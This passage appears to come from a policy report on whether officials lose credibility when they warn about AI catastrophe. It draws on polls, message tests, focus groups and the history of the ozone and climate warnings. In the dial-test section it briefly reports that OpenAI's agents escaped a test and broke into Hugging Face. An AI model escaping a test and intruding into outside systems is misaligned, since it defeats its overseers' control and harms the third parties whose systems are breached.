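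People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The security specialists in the IST survey leaned the same way. But loss of control is not a fringe worry among the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

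The partisan gap in concern about AI is newer than officials might assume. In 2023, 45 percent of conservatives and 42 percent of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 44 percent of conservatives and 61 percent of liberals, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious."

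A Republican who warns about extinction has a less receptive audience than a Democrat does, but not a clearly hostile one. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it, with 63 percent support among Republicans. Poll respondents give up nothing by supporting a proposal, and opponents had not yet spent money attacking this one. Still, an official who expects ridicule would not predict that much Republican support for a socialist senator's plan.

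Much of the unease also dates from 2023 or earlier. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was 52 percent again in June 2026. Pew's question is about daily life, not catastrophe, but the results show that officials who were joking about AI in 2023 were already facing a worried public.

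### Caring about it

Polling on salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, is much less encouraging for anyone hoping to win votes with a warning. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters listed AI among their top two issues. Jain's headline figure is the 25 percent of voters who thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

About 2 percent of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and ranked AI near the top of their priorities. Roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected AI to end humanity treated it as a priority, compared with roughly one in eighteen of everybody else. Rounding could change these ratios a lot because the numbers are so small. But expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to how important people thought AI was, which is strange if they meant it.

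Many respondents who ticked "likely" may not have fully believed it, like people who tell pollsters that the country is finished. Others may think that politicians can't do anything about the danger, or that it is a long way off. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If he is right, voters' indifference could vanish quickly. The poll also came before the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, so the 6 percent figure may be out of date.

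Indifference is a different problem for an official than ridicule. A member of Congress who gives a speech about superintelligence to voters who half agree with her but care more about rents has wasted her time, but she hasn't necessarily lost anyone's respect. She also has little to gain. Voters do want something done about AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of respondents, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate it. The political scientist Matt Levendusky told ScienceBlog that this offered "real potential rewards to either party", but he was talking about having a convincing approach to AI, which a politician can have without mentioning extinction.

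### What the message tests measured

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four randomly chosen messages was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

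Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover. They add that films such as *The Terminator* help people picture losing control of AI but also make it feel like fantasy.

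This is good evidence about which messages get people to sign a petition, but weak evidence about ridicule. When people have to choose between messages, a theme can come last even if most people find it fairly persuasive. The test also didn't attach the messages to a speaker, so it can't show what people would think of a senator who used them. And three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, especially since one message can distort the result for a whole theme. The mental health theme did worse because of a single odd sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

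Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the result when they call existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", since they also report that it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. They deserve some credit for publishing a finding that can't have pleased them. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they concluded that most people respond differently.

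An official who raises extinction can also expect to be accused of distracting people from the harm AI is already doing, as *Nature*'s editorial did in 2023. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that accusation in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

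The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, extinction headlines reduced the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The drop did not reappear in their third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

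The accusation that raising such risks distracts the public seems mostly false, at least after people read some headlines in one sitting. This doesn't protect an official much, because opponents can accuse her of distracting people whether or not she does. The evidence also doesn't cover competition for staff inside a government.

### Trusting the person who says it

Researchers seem to have barely tested how a warning about AI catastrophe affects trust in the speaker. The obvious experiment would have a senator, a general or a scientist deliver the same warning to randomly chosen audiences and ask what people thought of the speaker. The closest thing to it is a set of focus groups.

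Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 in which conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they felt about each line. The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

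For its August script, Engagious cut the three executives and described how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, talk of catastrophe stopped sounding like fearmongering. The script also admitted that all this sounded like science fiction. Participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek* in response, but apparently still took the danger seriously. That is encouraging for officials who dread the film comparison, and it fits poorly with the idea that films make people dismiss the subject.

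The August script dropped the executives and added a real incident, so the dial tests can't separate the effects of those two changes. It also differed from the July script in other ways, such as replacing a complaint that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious published no numbers in its summary, and the groups were presumably small. It also set out to find a message that would build support for safety rules.

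The distrust of executives fits the polls, though. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some officials, such as Senator Sanders, cite those leaders for cover when they warn of extinction. That may work with liberals and fail with conservatives, who could reasonably suspect a sales pitch. The dial tests didn't include scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, so members of Congress who quote him may be taking less of a risk.

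Most experiments on speakers' credibility concern climate scientists who take a side on policy, so they are only indirect evidence about officials discussing AI. The best-known is by John Kotcher and colleagues (2017). According to *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), a scientist who advocated a position in an Associated Press interview didn't consistently lose credibility, and trust in climate scientists in general didn't fall. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, notes an exception for certain proposals, such as building nuclear power plants. In a later experiment, scientists who wrote opinion pieces suggesting education campaigns gained credibility, but those who called for regulation and mandates did not.

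If the same applies to AI, an official risks more by proposing a remedy than by describing the danger. That would fit the experience of the American advocate who got blank stares from congressional staff when he mentioned banning superintelligence.

Thürmer and colleagues ran two experiments in which Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists. In the first, 491 people compared a scientist who went to rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave public lectures and talked to the media. They rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second, 636 people compared a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They again rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the scientist's field less. Thürmer and colleagues call these effects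 "small but reliable". In the first experiment the gap was about 0.15 standard deviations, too small for most scientists to notice in daily life.

Other results suggest that audiences do not punish the speaker, but in some of these experiments participants may have overlooked the detail being tested. *Out of the labs and into the streets* reports that a scientist's involvement in a climate protest changed none of the outcomes measured in a large American sample. Only 29 percent of the participants who read about the protest mentioned the scientist's involvement when they described the article.

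A bigger problem is applying these findings to politics. *Controversy matters*, another experiment on scientists who advocate, acknowledges that participants read a short extract from an opinion piece with no opposing response. An official who says AI might end humanity will hear from opponents within hours. No online survey has reproduced anything like the White House laugh.

Politicians probably have less to lose than scientists in one respect, because people expect them to take sides, while scientists have a reputation for neutrality to protect. In a US survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans said scientists should be active in policy debates. Civil servants and intelligence officers are closer to the scientists' position, because ministers value their advice for being apolitical.

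### Blunt talk to a willing audience

Nate Soares, who thinks softened warnings do harm, has tested a blunt one. On 11 March 2026 he spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how respondents rated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median respondent chose the range around 50 percent before the event and the range around 70 percent afterwards.

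Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Most of the audience didn't change their answer.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they were unlikely to laugh at its author. About 180 attended, but only 89 filled in both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and some of them may have left unimpressed. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote both the book and the study. The study supports the conclusion that a blunt warning can persuade newcomers who are curious enough to attend. People who had come for something else, such as a town hall meeting about road repairs, would be a harder test.

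The event is more useful for showing how much the choice of audience matters. When Kestin and Soares asked people before the talk whether they agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, 93 percent did. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent did. The years differ, and AI improved a lot in between. But a speaker who used the students' reaction to predict the voters' would have been badly wrong, and the more educated group was more sceptical. Officials and their staff tend to have spent more time with people like the students.

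### Colleagues and experts

The best evidence of a penalty is still the senior committee Democrat's remark to Solender about extreme predictions and credibility, made after a young researcher resigned from Anthropic. The lawmaker was describing people who come to lobby, not members of Congress. Lobbyists have no votes or committee seats in Congress, and a colleague who said the same thing might get more patience.

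The lawmaker also thought the researcher was wrong, and people naturally trust someone less when they think that person's prediction is false. That penalty would disappear if the listener changed his mind. The penalty that keeps a worried official silent would apply even when the listener privately suspects she is right. One quotation isn't enough to tell which of the two the researcher faced. In the same conversation, the lawmaker conceded that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI and supported a special committee on it.

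Local officials had already grown more pessimistic about AI by mid-2023. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The share who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent.

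The survey's main findings concern surveillance, misinformation, jobs and democracy. None is about extinction, so the survey can't show how a mayor would react to a colleague who raised it. But 52 percent of respondents felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt well enough informed. People who can't judge an argument have to judge the person making it, by their job, their manner and who agrees with them. Such an audience would probably respond better to a respectable speaker than to a strange one presenting the same evidence.

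Officials often look to experts to find out what they can safely say, and whether experts punish the speaker matters even more than whether the public does. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

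At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent, since someone can think that a danger deserves researchers' attention and that newspapers exaggerate it. Officials could therefore accurately quote the 77 percent to support concern or the 43 percent to dismiss it. Answers also varied by group. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strong agreement that the risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The response rate was 10 percent, so the people who replied may not be representative.

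In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The median was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent. An official could therefore accurately say either that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in twenty or that the average estimate is about one in six. The second statement will get more attention and probably more sneering.

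*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, which questions a panel of experts in several rounds, with 272 experts and 24 types of risk. Each expert could name three top concerns for the five years to 2030. Only 26.8 percent of them chose the most common concern, weapons and cyberattacks, so an official who waits for experts to agree on the main danger before speaking will wait a long time. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity, so the dangers experts worry about most are not always the ones they consider most severe.

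### Which officials overestimate the penalty

Researchers don't appear to have asked officials how much they think giving a warning would hurt them, so nobody can compare those fears directly with how audiences react. The closest thing to a measured expectation is the mistaken prediction that no lawmaker would sign ControlAI's statement.

Elected officials probably overestimate the penalty from voters. Around half to three-quarters of Americans say they are worried about some version of the danger. Dial tests found that comparisons to films didn't make the message fail, and experiments on scientists who speak out found small penalties or none. Voters mostly respond with indifference. However, none of this evidence accounts for an opponent with an advertising budget, and a Republican in a safe seat who has to win over primary voters faces a less worried electorate than the national numbers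 suggest.

Fear of colleagues, committee leaders and superiors is harder to dismiss, because the only direct testimony from such an audience describes a penalty. These audiences are also small, so one sceptic can matter a great deal. A member of Congress can keep her seat even if her committee chairman thinks she is silly, because her job depends on voters, but a civil servant whose minister thinks he is silly may have no one else to appeal to. A permanent secretary who had read all the polls could still sensibly tell a junior colleague to leave superintelligence out of the briefing.

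How a warning is phrased may matter as much as who hears it. The committee's senior Democrat objected to "extreme predictions", and far more Americans accept that AI could threaten humanity than that it probably will. An official who says that AI agents have already broken out of a test, and that worse is possible, needs much less trust from listeners than one who predicts when the world will end. If officials don't distinguish between these statements, they will expect to be punished as much for the modest one as for the extreme one, and will avoid making either.

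## Climate and ozone: what early warners paid

Nobody knows yet whether the people who warn of an AI catastrophe are right. Earlier warnings about the ozone layer and the climate have proved sound, so it is easier to see how speaking early hurt the people who gave them and when it stopped hurting them. Governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer thirteen years after the first scientific paper on the danger. By 2016, climate scientists had been giving warnings for much longer than that, but some British members of Parliament (MPs) were still avoiding the words "climate change" so that people wouldn't roll their eyes.

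### Sherwood Rowland and the spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, fire extinguishers and spray cans. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper on what happens to them after use. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where harsh ultraviolet light splits off chlorine. The chlorine sets off a chain reaction that destroys thousands of ozone molecules for every CFC molecule. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Rowland (2024), he was later asked whether winning the Nobel Prize had been the most exciting moment of his career. He said no and chose the moment he realised how serious the finding was.

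Chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, but nobody had yet measured any such loss of ozone, so the damage was still a prediction, as an AI catastrophe is now. Critics in the trade press called the theory science fiction, and one magazine, *Aerosol Age*, speculated that Rowland worked for the KGB. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, which left Rowland and his colleagues to supply the evidence.

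Rowland described the danger and also campaigned for a ban. Brooks (2012) writes in *Sherwood Rowland* that colleagues shunned him for it. Almost no university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and industry groups didn't invite him for twelve years. Even James Lovelock, a scientist who later became a hero to environmentalists, complained of "missionary" zeal and asked for a "bit of British caution". But the National Academy of Sciences elected Rowland a member in 1978, while chemistry departments were still avoiding him.

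Rowland also made a damaging mistake in 1976. Defenders of CFCs had suggested that nitrogen compounds in the atmosphere might bind the chlorine, and Rowland announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 percent too pessimistic before he had checked the result thoroughly or let others review it. The Academy, which had been about to publish a report on CFCs, asked for more time. Two months later Rowland found an error in his calculations, but the report eventually came out with much weaker conclusions. The day after its release, the *New York Times* reported that the Academy recommended a curb on aerosols, while the *Washington Post* reported that it opposed a ban. Brooks suspects that pressure from colleagues may have rushed Rowland. That is plausible, since a scientist widely called a zealot has good reason to publicise anything that makes him look balanced.

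Brooks treats these years as a defeat and leaves out the 1978 US ban on CFC propellants in nearly all spray cans, which came seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. The ban was fairly easy because shoppers had already begun to avoid the cans, some companies had switched, and manufacturers could use other propellants or a simple pump. So officials did act on a contested prediction when people could do without the product.

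They got no further for years. The CFCs in refrigerators and foam had no such easy replacement, and the science became more reassuring. In 1979 the Academy expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 percent. An official still sounding the alarm in 1984 would have been right, despite contradicting the best evidence available at the time.

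### The ozone hole and the hats

In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every October. They had held the finding back until they saw similar losses at a second site, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, who wrote about the hole at the time. She put the October loss at 40 to 60 percent. Data from a NASA satellite quickly confirmed the finding. The satellite had been recording the losses, but its software had flagged such low readings as suspect.

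The United States then took a tough line abroad, and in November 1986 its negotiators began to call for a 95 percent cut in CFC production. By February 1987 they were publicly blaming Europe for the lack of an agreement, according to a *New York Times* story in a White House file at the Reagan Library (2024). The same file holds a list of sceptical questions about domestic rules, including a complaint that nobody seemed to appreciate the "ripple" effect across industries.

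Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, disliked regulation and wanted President Reagan to have alternatives to it. In May 1987 newspapers reported that he had suggested to a cabinet council that people could wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reports that environmental groups called for his resignation and named the idea the "Ray-Ban Plan". A spokesman for the company that made Ray-Bans laughed and offered to set him up as a distributor. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council pointed out that "animals, crops, fish and wildlife" weren't going to wear hats. TIME's *Environment* reported a week later that the laughs "still have not died down".

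People had mocked Rowland for predicting harm, and twelve years later they mocked a cabinet member, Hodel, for playing it down. They weren't entirely fair to him. His spokesman didn't know exactly how Hodel had phrased the suggestion, but said it was meant as one option among several. Hodel also complained that neither the president nor the cabinet council had formally approved the American negotiating position. The jokes about sunglasses probably kept most people from hearing this reasonable objection, just as ridicule can keep people from hearing a warning.

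Lee Thomas, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), answered Hodel within days by restating the goal of a 95 percent cut. In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts of roughly half. A year later Thomas was calling for a complete phase-out, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

### What ended the stigma

Brooks concludes that good science isn't enough and that action takes a disaster. Rowland similarly told Ochert, in *A warm weather warning*, that he feared governments would need another environmental crisis before they acted again. The dates only partly support this view. The spray-can ban came before the ozone hole was discovered. When countries signed the Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole, and some blamed winds or the sun. The aircraft measurements that pointed firmly to chlorine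 became public about two weeks after the signing, and American negotiators had deliberately based their case on the older theory.

The ozone hole frightened people before anyone could explain it. That seems to have been enough to make the subject respectable, because officials could now point to a map instead of a calculation.

The prospect of substitutes also helped. By 1987 the big manufacturers were developing new versions of the chemicals that wouldn't harm ozone, and they supported an international agreement. American firms had already lost the spray-can market at home and did not want more rules that their European competitors escaped. Their support let Thomas propose deep cuts without the whole industry calling him a crank.

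His allies also included the State Department and eventually the president. TIME suggests the issue had become personal for Reagan, who had been treated for skin cancer. But EPA officials had proposed further limits on CFCs in 1980, and their proposal failed. Champions seem to have succeeded when they had evidence to show and a replacement to offer. Of the three factors, the measurement probably did the most to end the ridicule, while the substitutes and the champions did more to produce the treaty.

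Ozone also had a political advantage. Sam Oltmans, a retired government scientist who measured ozone early in his career, said in Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football* (2017) that manufacturers resisted at first but that ozone never became a "political litmus test", as climate did. Some scientists kept doubting the theory of ozone depletion long after politicians had stopped. In 1992, at a forum before the Rio environmental summit, Molina heard a Brazilian meteorologist call the theory a sham and blame sea spray and volcanoes.

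### James Hansen and scientific caution

James Hansen was both a climate scientist and an official, as he ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. On 23 June 1988, he told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident that the planet's warming was more than natural variation, and that he could attribute it to the greenhouse effect with a high degree of confidence. Newspapers put his testimony on their front pages.

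Many of Hansen's colleagues thought he had gone too far. Richard Kerr of the journal *Science* reported a year later that they liked the attention the subject was getting in Congress but disliked how Hansen had got it. In 1989 the White House budget office altered his written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and Hansen told the senators so. In 2006 he complained publicly that NASA was controlling his contact with journalists. These were attempts by superiors to quiet him, not cases of a scientist holding back on his own. He kept his job until he retired in 2013, perhaps because he was already a director when he spoke up.

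Hansen's forecasts had a mixed record. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared old climate projections with later temperatures and found that Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 had predicted about 50% more warming than occurred. Most of the error came from his assumptions about future emissions, especially of methane and CFCs. The Montreal Protocol had cut CFC emissions, so the successful response to the ozone warning made his climate warning look exaggerated.

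In a 2007 paper, Hansen described scientists' caution about sea level rise, which he called scientific reticence. He believed that the ice sheets might break up much faster than official projections allowed, and that many specialists privately shared the worry. In a court case about car emissions, a lawyer for the manufacturers had asked him to name one glaciologist who agreed that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with people in the field. Hansen also argued that scientists fear crying wolf more than staying quiet while a disaster unfolds, because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner. An official with a four-year post faces the same timing problem over AI.

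James Hansen's evidence that scientists were reticent was mostly personal experience, and his own view of sea level was an outlier. To illustrate how fast ice loss could grow, he made a calculation that gave about five metres of rise by 2100, while most projections for that date are still around a metre or less. Some glaciologists he thought reticent may simply have disagreed with him.

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues looked for the same habit more systematically in 2013. They compared projections, mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, with later observations. Carbon dioxide had risen about as expected, and temperatures had stayed within the projected range. Sea level had risen by more than 3 millimetres a year, while the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 was under 2. Arctic summer sea ice had shrunk faster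 than most models predicted. They also found overestimates, but fewer. They called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it largely to scientists' norms of restraint and detachment.

In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic. The weather turned mild, no hole appeared, and critics accused them of scaremongering. Anyone who had been through that would hesitate before warning the public again.

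But a low projection doesn't show that scientists were afraid of looking dramatic. The IPCC's sea-level figures were low partly because nobody could model how fast ice sheets slide into the sea, and leaving out that contribution lowers the estimate whatever the scientists' temperament. The pattern also depends on which cases are chosen. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature and found no general tendency to guess low, and in 2007 the IPCC made a dramatic error when it reported that Himalayan glaciers could be gone by 2035. Brysse and colleagues showed that cautious errors are common enough to worry about, but they couldn't separate the effect of embarrassment from that of ignorance.

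Reports about AI will have the same ambiguity. Bengio's team gave a reassurance about loss of control that looked dated within months, but the report's evidence cutoff explains that better than timidity does.

### British MPs and the fear of being a zealot

The closest parallel to an official with private fears about AI comes from Westminster. *How Members of Parliament understand and respond to climate change* (Willis, 2018) reports interviews that Rebecca Willis held with 14 current and former MPs between February and June 2016. She asked about their working lives and then about climate change. She had approached 22, and the 14 she interviewed were six Conservatives, six Labour and two Liberal Democrats. Half had some record of activity on climate and half had little or none. She left out known climate sceptics because she wanted to know how people who accept the science decide what to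 do about it.

Politicians are easy to identify from a few details, even with their names changed, so Willis blended the interviews into four characters, using only the interviewees' own words.

"David", a composite of three fairly new MPs, speaks about climate at every opportunity. He thinks colleagues see him as a "freak", and calls speaking out a "career-limiting move". He softens his language and will use an economic argument if it wins people over. "Jonathan", also new, holds a marginal seat and says little about climate. He worries about becoming known for always going on about one issue, though the example he gave was a health condition.

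"Paul", a blend of three Conservatives and a Liberal Democrat, has the most elaborate strategy. He cares about climate change but thinks the phrase is "toxic", and says it is important "not to be a climate change zealot". When he argued for better public transport in his area, he left out carbon emissions because he expected "a rolling of eyes". He would rather pass climate policies on economic and social grounds and never mention the climate, which Willis calls policy by stealth. This report calls the same practice substitution when it involves AI, and Paul is one of the few politicians who have explained why they do it.

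"Stephanie" represents four Labour politicians, all former ministers. When Willis told her that others feared looking like outsiders, she was surprised and rather dismissive. "You've got to speak out," she said. She then called the MPs who had worked on the 2008 Climate Change Act "the obsessives". Both remarks make sense from a senior politician who has little left to lose by speaking and doesn't notice that she is one of the people the newer MPs fear.

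Because Paul is a composite of four people, readers can't tell whether one of them or all four feared being called a zealot, and nobody can calculate a percentage from the interviews. Most of the interviewees already knew Willis through Green Alliance, an environmental think tank where she had run workshops for MPs, so they may have blamed their silence on fear of seeming like zealots because that sounded better than a lack of interest.

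The interviews also revealed many reasons for silence unrelated to ridicule. Nearly all the MPs said that voters never raised the subject. David had knocked on thousands of doors without having a conversation about it. Willis, in *There's no political pressure to act on climate*, called this the striking message of her interviews. David also pointed out that no MP will ever put out a press release saying that climate change is fixed. Stephanie wanted to know what anyone could do. Local interests also play a part. *High emissions, low engagement*, which matched MPs' speeches with their constituents' carbon footprints, reports that MPs for carbon-intensive areas paid considerably less attention to cutting emissions.

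Willis eventually interviewed 23 current and former MPs for the wider project, and Green Alliance's *Building a political mandate for climate action* (2018) summarises the results. She and Steve Westlake then interviewed 15 sitting MPs about 2018 to 2023, a period of mass protests and record heat. The stigma around climate change had largely gone. *From stealth to pragmatism*, their account, describes the subject moving from an outsider's issue to the mainstream, with most MPs now arguing for action in general terms.

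MPs still worried about sounding extreme, but on different issues. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from 'stealth' to 'pragmatism'*, they were comfortable with renewable energy and green jobs, and wary of anything that affected people's cars or gas boilers. Campaigners who work with them suspected that many supported climate action only in words. *Politicians now talk of climate 'pragmatism' to delay action* (Westlake, 2025) quotes an MP who laughed in disbelief at calls for net zero emissions by 2025 or 2030 and predicted "a revolution in Britain", but later agreed that "we need to do more".

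Westlake sees this as a new form of delay. He wants faster cuts, and an MP could reply that a target nobody can meet deserves some laughter. But the same pattern could appear with AI. A member of Congress may soon be able to mention loss of control without embarrassment and still be laughed at for proposing to stop building superintelligence.

### What legislators think voters want

The MPs may have been wrong about the eye-rolling. On climate, unlike on AI, researchers have asked legislators' advisers to guess public opinion and then checked their guesses.

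*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. They estimated what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with various policies, and the researchers compared their answers with estimates built from large national surveys. Those surveys put support for limits on carbon dioxide between 50 and 82 percent across the districts and states, but 78 percent of the staffers guessed too low. For background checks on gun sales, 91 percent guessed too low.

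Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that Republican staffers overstated support for the conservative position on the five policies by 20 to 49 points, while Democratic staffers generally overstated it by 5 to 11. Staffers who heard more from business and conservative groups misjudged their constituents more. Working for a member in a tight race made little difference, even though elections are supposed to keep politicians in touch with voters.

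Only 101 people answered, 9.6 percent of those invited. They included more Democrats than congressional staff as a whole but were similar in most other respects. The survey also contains the best evidence on donors. The researchers asked staffers how many items on a list applied to them, without asking which ones. Some staffers got a longer list that included changing their mind about legislation after a group gave their boss money. Comparing the two groups' average counts suggested that about 45 percent had done so. No evidence this good exists on whether donations affect what officials say about AI.

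International delegates also underestimate public support for climate action. In *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025) asked 191 people at the 2024 assembly what share of the world's population would give 1 percent of their income to climate action. The average guess was 37 percent, while the figure from surveys was 69 percent. The University of Oxford, where the lead author works, noted that the attendees included at least 24 active negotiators and that their guesses were about as inaccurate as the public's own.

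Ordinary Americans also underestimate public support for climate policy, a case of pluralistic ignorance. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, had 6,119 adults estimate national support for four climate policies in 2021. Actual support ranged from 66 to 80 percent, while average guesses ranged from 37 to 43 percent. Democrats guessed too low as well. People with doctorates were off by 27 points and people who hadn't finished high school by 28.

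British results from 2026 are similar for legislators. Tyndall Centre's *Public seminar on politician and public support for decarbonisation* (2026) describes a twice-yearly survey in which MPs and the public both consistently underestimate support for renewables and net zero. *Revealed*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR, reports that support for the 2050 net zero target is about 60 percent and that Conservative MPs underestimate it by around 18 points.

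Even if MPs misjudged the level of public support, they may have noticed a real decline. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who wanted net zero before 2050 fell from 54 percent in 2021 to 29 percent. The share who saw no need to reach it by 2050, or wanted no target at all, rose from 9 to 26 percent.

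### Reasons to doubt the gap

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026), which draws on a poll of 143,000 people in 140 countries, reports that 51 percent of Americans think climate change is a very serious threat to their country, but only 10 percent believe that most others think so. The British figures are 53 and 15 percent.

These numbers exaggerate how much people underestimate one another's concern, because one question is about the respondent's own view and the other is about what most people think. Across high-income countries, 49 percent chose "very serious" for themselves. Someone who knew that figure could not have said that most people shared the view, yet would be counted as underestimating others' concern. The American gap disappears if "somewhat serious" answers are included. About 71 percent of Americans saw at least a somewhat serious threat, and about 74 percent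 thought most others did. The gap is harder to explain this way in a country like Portugal, where 66 percent chose "very serious" and 24 percent thought most others would.

Sparkman and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for percentages. But people who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near the middle, so they underestimate high numbers and overestimate low ones. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* reports this pattern in five experiments with 5,081 participants in all. People underestimated broad support for climate action and overestimated how many others donate money or get politically involved. This tendency probably explains some of the gap in the American results, but it can't explain all of it, because the average guesses fell below 50 percent when actual support was above it.

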